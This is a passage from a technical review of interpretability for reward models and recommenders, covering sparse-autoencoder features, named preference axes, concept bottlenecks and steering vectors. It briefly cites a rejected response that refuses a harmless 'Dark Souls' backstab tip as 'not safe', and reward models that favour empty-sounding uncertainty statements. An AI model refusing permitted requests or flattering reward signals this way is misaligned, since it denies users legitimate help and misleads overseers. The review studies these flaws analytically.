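The table compares some of the published names with the examples or explanations that accompany them.

| Method | Name | Evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
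| SARM | Harmful actions and advice | Offers to steal card details; advice to delete evidence of hacking | Good |
| SARM | Numerical calculations and problem-solving | Algebra; calculations of heat | Good |
| SARM | Ethical considerations | A warning about sensitive information; an offer to answer more questions | Partial |
| SARM | Derogatory and offensive | A joke set in a bar; advice to live frugally and use aliases | Poor |
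| SAFER | Disrespectful language | Insults and swearing | Good |
| SAFER | Harmful or unsafe content | Text about avoiding harm and showing respect | Opposite |
| SparseRM, for truthfulness | Wrong, untrue remarks | Name taken from a public catalogue | Plausible |
| SparseRM, for truthfulness | Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling | Name taken from a public catalogue | Unclear |

Liu and colleagues looked up the ten leading features for truthfulness and connected four of them to judging whether a statement is correct. Two of the four are in the table, and the other two are "negation or disagreement" and "concluding or summarizing statements". The last could easily reflect how the answers were written.

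SAFER's misnamed feature, number 11702, is stronger in rejected responses, so the method counts it as a sign of danger. But the feature's explanation describes text that avoids harm, and one example suggests why annotators might reject such text. A user asks for tips on a "backstab" move in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected response refuses, saying this is not a safe activity. "Moralising" might be a better name for the feature. In another example, the chosen response declines to write an offensive story about a character with a French accent, and the comparison gets a negative safety score.

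SAFER's top-ranked feature has the reverse problem. GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet it is stronger in the chosen responses. Refusals often mention the thing they refuse, so a description based on topic may not show whether a response promotes the material or refuses to. The rating scale didn't separate the two either, because it gave the top mark to "unsafe content or refusal". Human raters agreed with GPT-4o's ratings for over 80% of 500 sampled features, but they used the same scale.

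Several of SARM's positive features may respond more to how a response ends than to the content they are named for. The examples for "calculations and programming" include two final answers to maths problems and a closing remark that an approach makes a program easier to maintain, which is also an example for "general advice". The examples for "guidance and support" include a goodbye and an offer of further help. SARM scores a response from its last token, so a feature that detects a proper ending could be useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each feature's examples formed a consistent pattern, but did not report whether the names predict which new responses activate the features.

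Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found this kind of problem in features meant to capture good reasoning, which were largely signs that the model had finished. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations during high-reward and low-reward attempts at problems. A small set of features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none). But three superficial cues (length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer) also distinguished the groups, with an AUC of 0.70. The model boxed its answer in 99% of the high-reward attempts and 69% of the low-reward ones. An SAE that had not been trained on data selected by reward didn't separate the groups at all.

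### Whether the same features return

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data with different random initializations and found that only 30% of the features in one large SAE were shared between runs.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar test to study the effect of training data size. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both methods chose the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The table shows the fraction of features in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B that matched features in an SAE trained on 500 million activations. BatchTopK SAEs keep only the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs, while ReLU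 SAEs use a penalty to encourage sparsity.

| Activations used in training | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

After training on 25 to 50 million activations, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the full one, although their features were still changing. SARM's SAE was trained on about 50 million activations, one per sentence, and like SAFER's it keeps only a fixed number of the most strongly active features. These results suggest that many of SARM's features could change with more data, though Ghosh and colleagues didn't test either method.

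The percentages may overstate how reproducible the features are. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same position in both SAEs' lists. That would be unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values.

In the examples, one pair of features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 had nearly the same description in both SAEs, "comparative adjectives and adverbs". In another pair, with a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature's description was about medical topics such as cancer and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

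A June 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, supports a less pessimistic reading of the variation. It found that the unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across runs. This resembles the rotation problem in matrix factorization, where the data determine the space but not the axes. An overseer might then be able to tell that a group of features concerns harm, as SAFER's 32 do, but not what any individual feature means.

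### Features with random directions

Even reproducible features could score well for reasons other than meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by restricting how parts of the SAE learn. One version freezes the decoder, so each feature keeps its random initial direction, but the encoder can still learn when to activate it. Another freezes the encoder, so the pattern that triggers each feature stays random while its direction and threshold can change. A third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, which lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its initial direction at 0.8 or above.

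They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing features can make the language model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still saying that Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model name 200 features and use the names to predict which texts activate them. The predictions were correct 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the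 soft-frozen one, whose features had names such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

With so many features, one will match almost any concept by chance, so the probing result has the same weakness as the result for the best of 100 reward heads.

"Random" also needs some qualification. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point u can be written as

v = 0.8u + 0.6t

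where t is any direction perpendicular to u. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random u is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so training can choose t to point almost exactly at the concept and give v a cosine of about 0.6 with it. That is a long way from the near-zero cosine it started with. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64. So the soft-frozen SAE doesn't need much freedom, but it does have some.

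No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The paper's main comparison uses the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing. Across all tests at this sparsity, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

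A good name for a soft-frozen feature doesn't establish that the reward model itself represents the named concept as a unit. A feature called "kindness" may well be active on kind words, because its encoder learned to respond to them, and the name would pass a fidelity test even though the feature's direction is still mostly arbitrary. SARM's random encoder and SparseRM's random directions are similar controls, but the researchers used them only to compare accuracy, not to test whether the random features could also be named.

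Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth kind, TopK, which SARM and SAFER use, recovered 43%. On Gemma's activations, however, TopK did no better than the others against the frozen versions. An SAE could therefore easily miss a concern that seldom comes up in a preference dataset, even if it matters a good deal when it does come up.

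### Replies from smaller and larger SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had 32 times as many features as dimensions, and this ratio, called overcompleteness, may explain part of their result. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the soft-frozen baseline on their synthetic shoppers. It performed about as well as their 300-feature SAE only when the embeddings had few dimensions, such as 16, the low end of their range, where the ratio was about 19. They did not test the baseline on real customers and films, where the ratio was 4.

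SARM's ratio is 16 and SAFER's is 8, so it is hard to guess which result applies to them. Movva and colleagues' SAEs have only 32 features for 1,536 dimensions, so there are far fewer chances for one to match a concept by luck.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a reason to expect some features to return. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few items in a long list of basic features, or atoms. They prove that if each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others, and the SAE has a suitable sparsity and is close to optimal, it recovers every atom that is common enough. If p_i is the share of texts in which atom i is active, an SAE with m features recovers the atom when

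p_i ≥ C × (the sum of p over all atoms outside the m most common)

for some constant C. Two SAEs trained on different data should then share the atoms that are common in both.

They tested this on two large text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%, which is a reason to doubt that Luo and colleagues' reward heads would reappear in another dataset.

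The 70% is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30% because Peng and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions, looked for a small SAE's features in larger ones, and used embeddings of whole texts. Their more common features were also more likely to persist, which fits the idea that instability is concentrated among rare ones.

The theory gives mixed support to the idea that a small SAE on a narrow dataset will be more stable. A small SAE needs to find only the most common features, which are the easiest to recover. But when m is 32, so many atoms may be left out that no atom meets the condition. Even for larger SAEs, if atom frequency falls off as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m, although the researchers' simulations recovered many more.

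Peng and colleagues suggest that small SAEs also save space by merging atoms into "molecules". One feature in their 4,096-feature SAE was active on both mathematical transforms and the Transformers robots, while their largest SAE represented the two separately. Movva and colleagues' feature for "social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes" could be a similar blend.

The papers on SARM, SAFER and SparseRM do not report how many of their features reappear when training is repeated from a different random initialization, and Peng and colleagues did not study reward models. Testing this would take little compute. Training SAFER's SAE and extracting its features took about 15 GPU-hours, so a developer could repeat the process ten times in about 150 GPU-hours and count how many of the 32 safety features reappear with the same names and the same effect on the reward.

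## Axes built from concerns named in advance

Researchers can also choose a name first and then fit an axis to it. A name such as "safety" then stays the same in every training run, so nobody has to match features between runs. But the fitted axis may track something other than what its name describes, and the list of names may leave out things that people care about.

Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, did this with tags that MovieLens users attached to films, such as "funny" and "violent". They trained a matrix factorization with 50 factors on the ratings alone. Then, for each tag, they looked for a direction along which films with the tag lie further than films without it. People disagree about how violent a film must be to deserve the tag, so the most accurate methods compared only films tagged by the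 same person.

For 164 common tags, the directions put about 80% of new pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The recommender was trained without the tags, so this is good evidence that its space contains information about these qualities, but weaker evidence that each direction measures its quality well. In a simulation where Göpfert and colleagues knew every item's true level of each quality, the directions ordered 97% of pairs correctly, but their ranking of all the items had a correlation of only 0.67 with the true one.

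A linear axis also can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of something, such as for films that are somewhat violent. If a user's weight on violence is positive, the model predicts that more violence is always better, and if it is negative, that less is always better. Directions taken from the hidden layers of a neural recommender avoid this restriction because later layers can respond to them nonlinearly. Using these directions raised the accuracy slightly, to 82%.

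### Reward models with named parts

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that predicts a list of named concepts, and the model then has to compute its final answer from those predictions alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model of this kind:

r(x,y) = w(x) · c(x,y)

Here c holds the response's scores on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The weights w depend on the prompt, so correctness can have more weight for a maths question than for a request for a poem.

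Training requires labels that show which of two responses does better on each concept, and ten labels per pair would be expensive to collect from people. Laguna and colleagues therefore let the model choose which labels to request. Their best rule estimates how much a label would reduce the model's uncertainty:

expected gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

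The averages are over versions of the model that are plausible given the data so far. If half of them assign a 95% probability to the first response being more honest and half assign 95% to the second, the gain is about 0.71 bits. If every version assigns 50% to each, the gain is zero, because the label is random under all of them.

The labels came from GPT-4o, and the responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. The rule improved the model's accuracy on the concepts faster than choosing labels at random, while its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. Laguna and colleagues plot both accuracies but don't give numbers. They computed the preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts rather than collecting people's choices, so the experiment can't show whether those concepts cover what people want.

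Better concept scores surprisingly didn't improve predictions of preferences that depended only on those concepts. This may be due to noise, or to leakage, which is a known weakness of concept bottlenecks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as information in predicted concept values beyond whether the concept is present. Training a model on concepts and preferences together encourages leakage. If longer responses tend to win, for example, the model can predict preferences better by raising the "readability" score a little for long responses. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes one measure for extra information about the final answer and another for information about one concept in another concept's score.

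Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, reduce such mixing by creating examples that differ in one quality at a time. They chose 19 attributes in advance, nine for style (such as formality and humour) and ten from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values (such as tradition and security). A large language model rewrote Reddit comments at several levels of each attribute, and a small model learned to tell the levels apart. The full system learns how much weight each Reddit community gives to each attribute. The learned weights indicate that r/AskHistorians values long answers and r/MaliciousCompliance values sarcasm.

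PrefPalette was 46.6% more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting which comments got more votes across 45 communities. GPT-4o had no training on those votes, so a more relevant comparison is with an ordinary reward model trained on posts and comments, which PrefPalette also beat. However, PrefPalette's predictions don't have to depend on the attributes alone. The system also takes the comment itself as input, and during training Li and colleagues gradually withdraw the attribute information until the system can work without it. The weights may therefore describe a community's tastes correctly while leaving out some of the reasons for a prediction.

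The reward model in Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also keeps the text embedding h and adds four named measurements. These are the response's length, whether it is a refusal, its toxicity, and how similar its meaning is to that of the prompt. For a single measurement f, the reward has the form

r = w · h + φf + f(ψ · h)

The last term lets the measurement change how the model weighs the text. The table shows results on HH-RLHF for the best of the ten language models tested.

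| Added to the text | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 72% |
| Refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| All four | 0.84 | 83% |

These gains are surprising because the measurements barely differ between chosen and rejected responses. The average length was 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, and the detector marked 72–73% of both groups as refusals. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the measurements matter in combination. In their formula, this could happen when both responses in a pair count as refusals (f = 1), because the φ terms then cancel and the gap in reward becomes (w + ψ) · Δ instead of w · Δ. The refusal label would then indicate the kind of conversation rather than a trait people like or dislike.

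The name is doubtful too, because a detector that marks nearly three-quarters of responses is probably detecting more than refusals. Some of the gain may also come from a weak baseline, since Movva and colleagues' ordinary reward model reached an AUC of 0.789 on a filtered version of HH-RLHF without any added measurements.

### From a list of reasons to a direction

In all these systems, researchers or users supplied the names. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead get them by asking a language model why people might choose one option over another. They applied this method to moral dilemmas, films, wines and language models' responses.

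The method starts with 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different. For each pair, the language model Qwen3-32B gives five reasons to choose the first option and five to choose the second, for a total of about 1,000 reasons. It then merges these into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into 10 named dimensions for dilemmas and films, or 15 for wines and language-model responses. Each dimension has a description of its low and high ends.

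One of the dimensions for moral dilemmas is "privacy". Its low end, "public", is for actions that involve exposure or social visibility, such as sharing personal experiences publicly. Its high end, "private", is for actions that protect personal boundaries, such as keeping personal matters private. Turning this description into a direction requires a privacy score for each of 300 actions.

The language model compares pairs of actions and judges which action in each pair is more private, or whether the difference is negligible. Each action appears in about 30 comparisons. The language model judges every pair in both orders, and the researchers discard inconsistent verdicts. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining verdicts to give each action a score. For example, if keeping a matter private scores 1 and sharing it scores −1, the Bradley-Terry model gives an 88% chance that the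 language model will judge the first action more private.

The last step connects these scores to the actions' embeddings φ, which have 4,096 numbers each. Ridge regression finds the direction v that minimises

Σ (s − v · φ)² + α‖v‖²

The first part penalises errors in predicting the privacy scores. The second penalises large coefficients. Without it, infinitely many directions could fit the scores perfectly, because there are 4,096 coefficients and only 300 actions. The researchers choose α by checking predictions on actions left out of the fit, then rescale v to length one.

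If two actions differ by 0.5 along v and a person's weight on privacy is 2, privacy adds 1 to the gap between the actions' scores. If the scores were otherwise equal, the person's chance of choosing the more private action would rise from 50% to 73%.

If Φ is the table of embeddings, with one row per action, the solution before rescaling is

v = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + αI)⁻¹ s

The direction v is a weighted sum of the 300 embeddings, so it can pick up anything that tends to accompany privacy in those actions. If the private actions are mostly about families and the public ones about workplaces, v will partly separate families from workplaces. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared v with a simpler direction, the average embedding of the most private actions minus that of the least private. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.80, which suggests that the regression worked as intended. But both directions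 come from the same scores and actions, so the simpler one would also pick up whatever accompanies privacy.

A better test of the name would be how well v predicts privacy scores for new actions, but the researchers don't report this. Before the main task, each participant also did five practice trials, choosing which of two options was higher on a dimension, and the computer marked the answers against the language model's scores. These roughly 4,500 human judgements could have provided another test, but the paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the model.

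### Low variance and good predictions

The table shows how much of the variation among options the named axes capture. The fourth column gives this as a share of what the same number of principal components capture. Independence is 1 when an axis is uncorrelated with all the others and approaches 0 when it is redundant.

| Domain | Named axes | Variance captured | Compared with principal components | Average independence |
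|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 58% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 47% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53% | 0.90 |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14% | 0.54 |

Ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 0.24% of the variance on average, so the named axes clearly describe real differences among options. They do worst on language-model responses, where names such as "practicality", "actionability" and "efficiency" overlap. The 14% figure is too high because it repeatedly counts the variance that overlapping axes share. Counting it once gives about 8%. This set of axes came from only 50 responses.

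A quality can account for little variance and still predict choices well, as with emoji in chatbot responses. Humour accounts for 2.2% of the variance among the films, but if someone chose films only by how funny they were, a model could predict their choices from that 2.2% alone. The other differences, such as setting and cast, would only make the person's taste harder to detect.

Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited 450 people to judge dilemmas and 449 to choose films, and preregistered their hypotheses. Each person made 20 choices, and the model predicted each choice from the other 19. For one group in each study, they compared the ten named axes with ten random directions. Predictions from the named axes were 8.1 percentage points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

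Random directions are an easy baseline, and every participant's choices were tested against the same ten random directions. Principal components are a harder baseline. The named axes predicted choices better than ten principal components did on dilemmas and about as well on films, although the named axes captured only about half as much variance.

Twenty choices are still very little data. Even when the researchers simulated people whose preferences depended only on the named axes, the model predicted just 56–65% of their choices correctly. A small set of axes helps because the model has to learn only ten weights instead of 4,096. Principal components have the same advantage, so the film result doesn't show that the names themselves improve learning.

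### Letting people correct the model

Names do let people correct the model. In the other two groups, participants saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You value tradition adherence". One group could affirm or remove each inference, while the other could adjust it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The method averages these responses into a profile θ̄, then finds the person's weights θ by minimising

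−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term favours weights that fit the choices, the second favours small weights, and the third pulls the weights towards the profile. A larger μ gives the person's corrections more influence. The table shows how much accuracy changes when corrections are added to the same named axes. The settings were chosen by testing them on other participants.

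| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains are statistically significant, but the −0.7 is indistinguishable from zero. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more.

Affirming an inference may add little information because the inference came from the choice itself. If someone picks a comedy and the system proposes that they like humour, agreeing mostly repeats the evidence from the choice. If a person affirms every inference, θ̄ depends only on their choices. Removing an inference or moving it to another level does add information. People can therefore approve many statements without giving the model much new information, though this doesn't explain why affirming or removing inferences worked so well for dilemmas.

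### Approval without accuracy

After the 20 choices, participants in the correction groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one from the model with their corrections and one from the model without them. They rated which was more accurate on a six-point scale, where positive ratings favour the corrected summary. Both summaries came from the settings used during the experiment, which gave corrections more influence than the settings that later proved best. The table therefore gives the change in accuracy at the experiment's settings.

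| Type of correction | Domain | Preference for corrected summary | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | Dilemmas | +0.47 | +1.8 points |
| Choose a level | Dilemmas | +0.64 | +1.1 points |
| Affirm or remove | Films | +1.07 | +0.1 points |
| Choose a level | Films | +1.37 | +0.5 points |

People preferred the corrected summary in every group, but only the gain of 1.8 points is statistically significant. The preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, while the gains in accuracy were smaller.

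The clearest case is the film group that could affirm or remove inferences. These people strongly preferred the corrected summaries, but the corrections didn't improve predictions at either setting. The estimated change was −0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +0.7 based on the reported effect size. That interval is narrow enough to rule out a gain close to the 4.5 points seen on dilemmas.

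One likely reason is that participants had helped write the summaries. Someone who has just agreed several times that they love suspense will probably recognise themselves in a profile that lists suspense first, whether or not suspense guides their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that film tastes are easier to put into words, which could make a film profile feel convincing.

Participants also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate, by 0.70 points in this group. These ratings are stronger evidence because people were judging a predicted choice instead of a description of themselves. But they rated only one prediction from each model, on pairs selected because the models tended to disagree and one of them was confident. They also saw the prediction before giving their opinion, which may have influenced them. The 20 choices that each person made without seeing a prediction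 are better evidence of accuracy.

Other studies have found similar gaps. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which people's ratings of how well a written profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well the recommendations performed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations written independently of the model's reasoning as the most helpful. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing explanation can hide that other factors produced the answer.

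Approval of an explanation is therefore not evidence that it is true. A developer who selected axes by how much users liked the descriptions could end up with a persuasive list that predicts no better than before. Approval may still matter for other reasons, for instance if people want a say in how a system describes them.

### What a list of names leaves out

The main objection to naming axes first is that the method can find only concerns that a person or language model has already identified. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this matters for reward models. It compares explanations chosen from a fixed list of attributes with freely written ones, using 300 pairs of responses and three explanations for each pair.

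To pass, an explanation had to name a quality that raised the lower-scoring response's reward when a rewrite added it and lowered the higher-scoring response's reward when a rewrite removed it. When GPT-4o chose attributes from the list, 19–23% of its explanations passed, depending on the reward model, compared with 35–38% when it wrote its own. Explainers that He and colleagues had trained on the results of such rewrites reached 38–48%.

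The comparison between the two uses of GPT-4o is the most informative, because the same model produced both kinds of explanation. The free explanations could be more specific than attributes from the list, although most free explanations failed too. For example, the trained explainer found that one reward model may favour precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", even when they add nothing useful. Few people would put that on a list in advance. However, attributes from the list also scored much lower for describing the direction of the difference correctly, so some of them may have failed because they were vague rather than because the list lacked the right concern.

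Names that suit one reward model may also mean little in another. *reward-lens* (2026) fitted directions for confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, moving a response's internal representation along the "agreement" direction raised the reward linearly. In ArmoRM, the effects were about 1% as large. Different reward scales could explain some of that gap, but the directions were also less aligned with ArmoRM's reward (highest cosine 0.080, compared with 0.340 in Skywork), even though ArmoRM's designers built it from scores on named objectives.

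Wojtowicz and colleagues partly answer the objection by taking names from reasons that a language model gives for actual pairs of options, which can produce names the researchers would not have thought of. But they tell the model to avoid judgements of quality and give "It has better acting" as an example of a bad answer, so people who choose films for the acting are unlikely to get an axis that describes their taste. None of the 15 axes for language-model responses is about refusals either, although Movva and colleagues found that refusals had the largest effect on votes in LMArena. This may be because the sample of 50 responses contained few refusals.

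A stronger reply is that a short list can be useful without being complete. A model can't learn thousands of weights from only a few of a person's choices, and in the experiments ten sensible axes worked much better than ten random ones. *SteerEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recommenders that describe each user in ordinary language. These recommenders were about as accurate as other systems in most earlier studies, and they may have an advantage when little is known about a user.

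This reply works for learning a person's tastes but not for finding out what a reward model has learned. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method ignores every difference between options that lies off the named axes. That helps when the ignored difference is the alphabetical order of two universities, which probably didn't influence the student. But a reward model can learn to rely on differences that no sensible person would give as a reason, and an analysis restricted to sensible reasons would miss them.

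## Whether a steering direction represents the concern it changes

Researchers can also test a name chosen in advance by steering a language model along the axis and reading its output. If adding αv, a multiple of a "politeness" vector v, makes the text more polite, and adding a random vector of the same length does not, then something in v causes the change. A fidelity score can't establish this because it is only a correlation.

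Showing that v represents politeness is harder. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for politeness and formality, and v is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Adding v makes the text more polite, even though formality is the larger component of v. As with edits to a recommender's features, a change in one quality is weak evidence that the direction represents that quality unless someone also measures what else changed.

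### One vector under 21 names

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, computed vectors for 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality, in three small language models. Most of their scenarios involve several values at once. In the usual method, a model writes one response that follows all of a scenario's values and another that violates them all, and this pair is used to compute the vector for each of those values. The resulting vectors had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another, and each was close to a general direction for complying with values rather than violating them. Testing only the "innovation" vector would not reveal that the "confidentiality" vector was nearly the same.

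To isolate a value, Mittal and colleagues generated one response from a prompt that listed all the scenario's values and another from a prompt that left that value out. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the second response did not follow the missing value and that both followed at least half of the others. The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 and 0.10 in two models and to 0.45 in the third.

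Less overlap did not give separate control of each value. Mittal and colleagues divided the average change in the target value by the average absolute change in the others. The ratios for the three models were −0.53, −0.14 and 0.45, so in two of them steering towards a value reduced compliance with it on average. The test is strict because random variation also increases the denominator, but steering with a vector that represents a value should at least increase compliance with that value. In one model, steering with only the vectors for a scenario's own values did better than steering with a single combination of all the vectors, but in the other two it did worse.

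An unweighted combination was still useful for control. When the prompt also listed the values, the combination raised the share of responses that followed all of them from 67.4% to 69.6%, from 72.1% to 75.2% and from 60.5% to 72.6%. The first two gains are not statistically significant.

### Steering one value and measuring the rest

Schwartz's theory of basic values predicts what the side effects should be. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry*, by Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), used a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. They built vectors for all 20 with seven methods, subtracted the average vector, and compared the cosine between each pair of vectors with the cosine of the angle between the corresponding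 values on the circle.

The table shows results for the base version of the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The gain is how much more often the model picks the answer that fits the target value, and the match is a rank correlation. The unsteered activations had a match of 0.22.

| Method | Source of the vector | Gain, percentage points | Match to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Activation differences | 11.7 | 0.46 |
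| SAS | Activation differences in SAE features | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 9.7 | 0.27 |
| OPT | Fitted to produce the right answers | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| BiPO | Fitted to produce the right answers | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| COLD-Steer | Fitted to produce the right answers | 5.5 | 0.03 |

SAS and OPT change the target value almost equally well, but only SAS's vectors are related to one another much as the theory predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the other 19. After they adjusted for each vector's strength and how easy each value was to change, SAS's vectors, which come from activation differences, tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. OPT's fitted vectors showed almost no such pattern.

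Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the fitted vectors rely on shortcuts. One possible shortcut is favouring human writing, because people wrote most of the answers that fit a value and a language model wrote the neutral alternatives. A vector that did only this could raise the score for every value.

The match to the circle could also come from overlap in the examples. Many examples carry several value labels, and if neighbouring values share examples, their vectors will be similar for that reason alone. When Abootorabi and colleagues used a sample in which about half the examples had a single label, the match fell from 0.461 to 0.325 for CAA and from 0.223 to 0.122 for the unsteered activations. Some of the match therefore remains, but even the best match, 0.51, leaves most of the variation in the cosines unexplained.

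Overlap matters in practice because developers want to combine vectors. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), for example, adds the vectors for several target values. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) finds that interference between vectors is the main obstacle to steering several traits at once, so it trains each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) finds that forcing the vectors to be perpendicular reduces the overlap between personality traits but makes steering much less effective, perhaps because the traits share structure that the model needs to write coherently.

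### Traits that barely move

A steering direction may represent a trait correctly and still have little effect if the model already shows that trait strongly. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits and had a language model score the results from 0 to 100. Nine traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, rose by an average of only 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other, but all nine had scored at least 70 before steering. General traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, rose by averages of 21.4 and 11.3 points in the same two models. For a trait that is already strong, subtracting the direction would be a better test, because the score has more room to fall.

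Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points below the level each reached alone. This never happened when one of the traits was strong by default.

A single direction may not be able to represent some named concepts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering can shift dispositions such as neuroticism but not identities that depend on knowledge. A "Marie Curie" vector can change a response's style without supplying facts about her life.

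### Adding a vector that the model ignores

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token, when the activations at the steered layer are h. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately linear:

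o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a table that records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of h. Now suppose there is a vector v₀ that J sends to zero, so that Jv₀ = 0. The set of all such vectors is the null space of J. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ has the same approximate effect as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, are equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering results alone don't justify the claim that a vector represents a concept, although they accept that steering works.

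The algebra is correct if v₀ exists. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and a column for each of the few thousand coordinates of h, so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ has to be in the null space for every prompt. Even then, a push that doesn't affect the next token could affect later ones, because the model uses earlier activations to compute later tokens.

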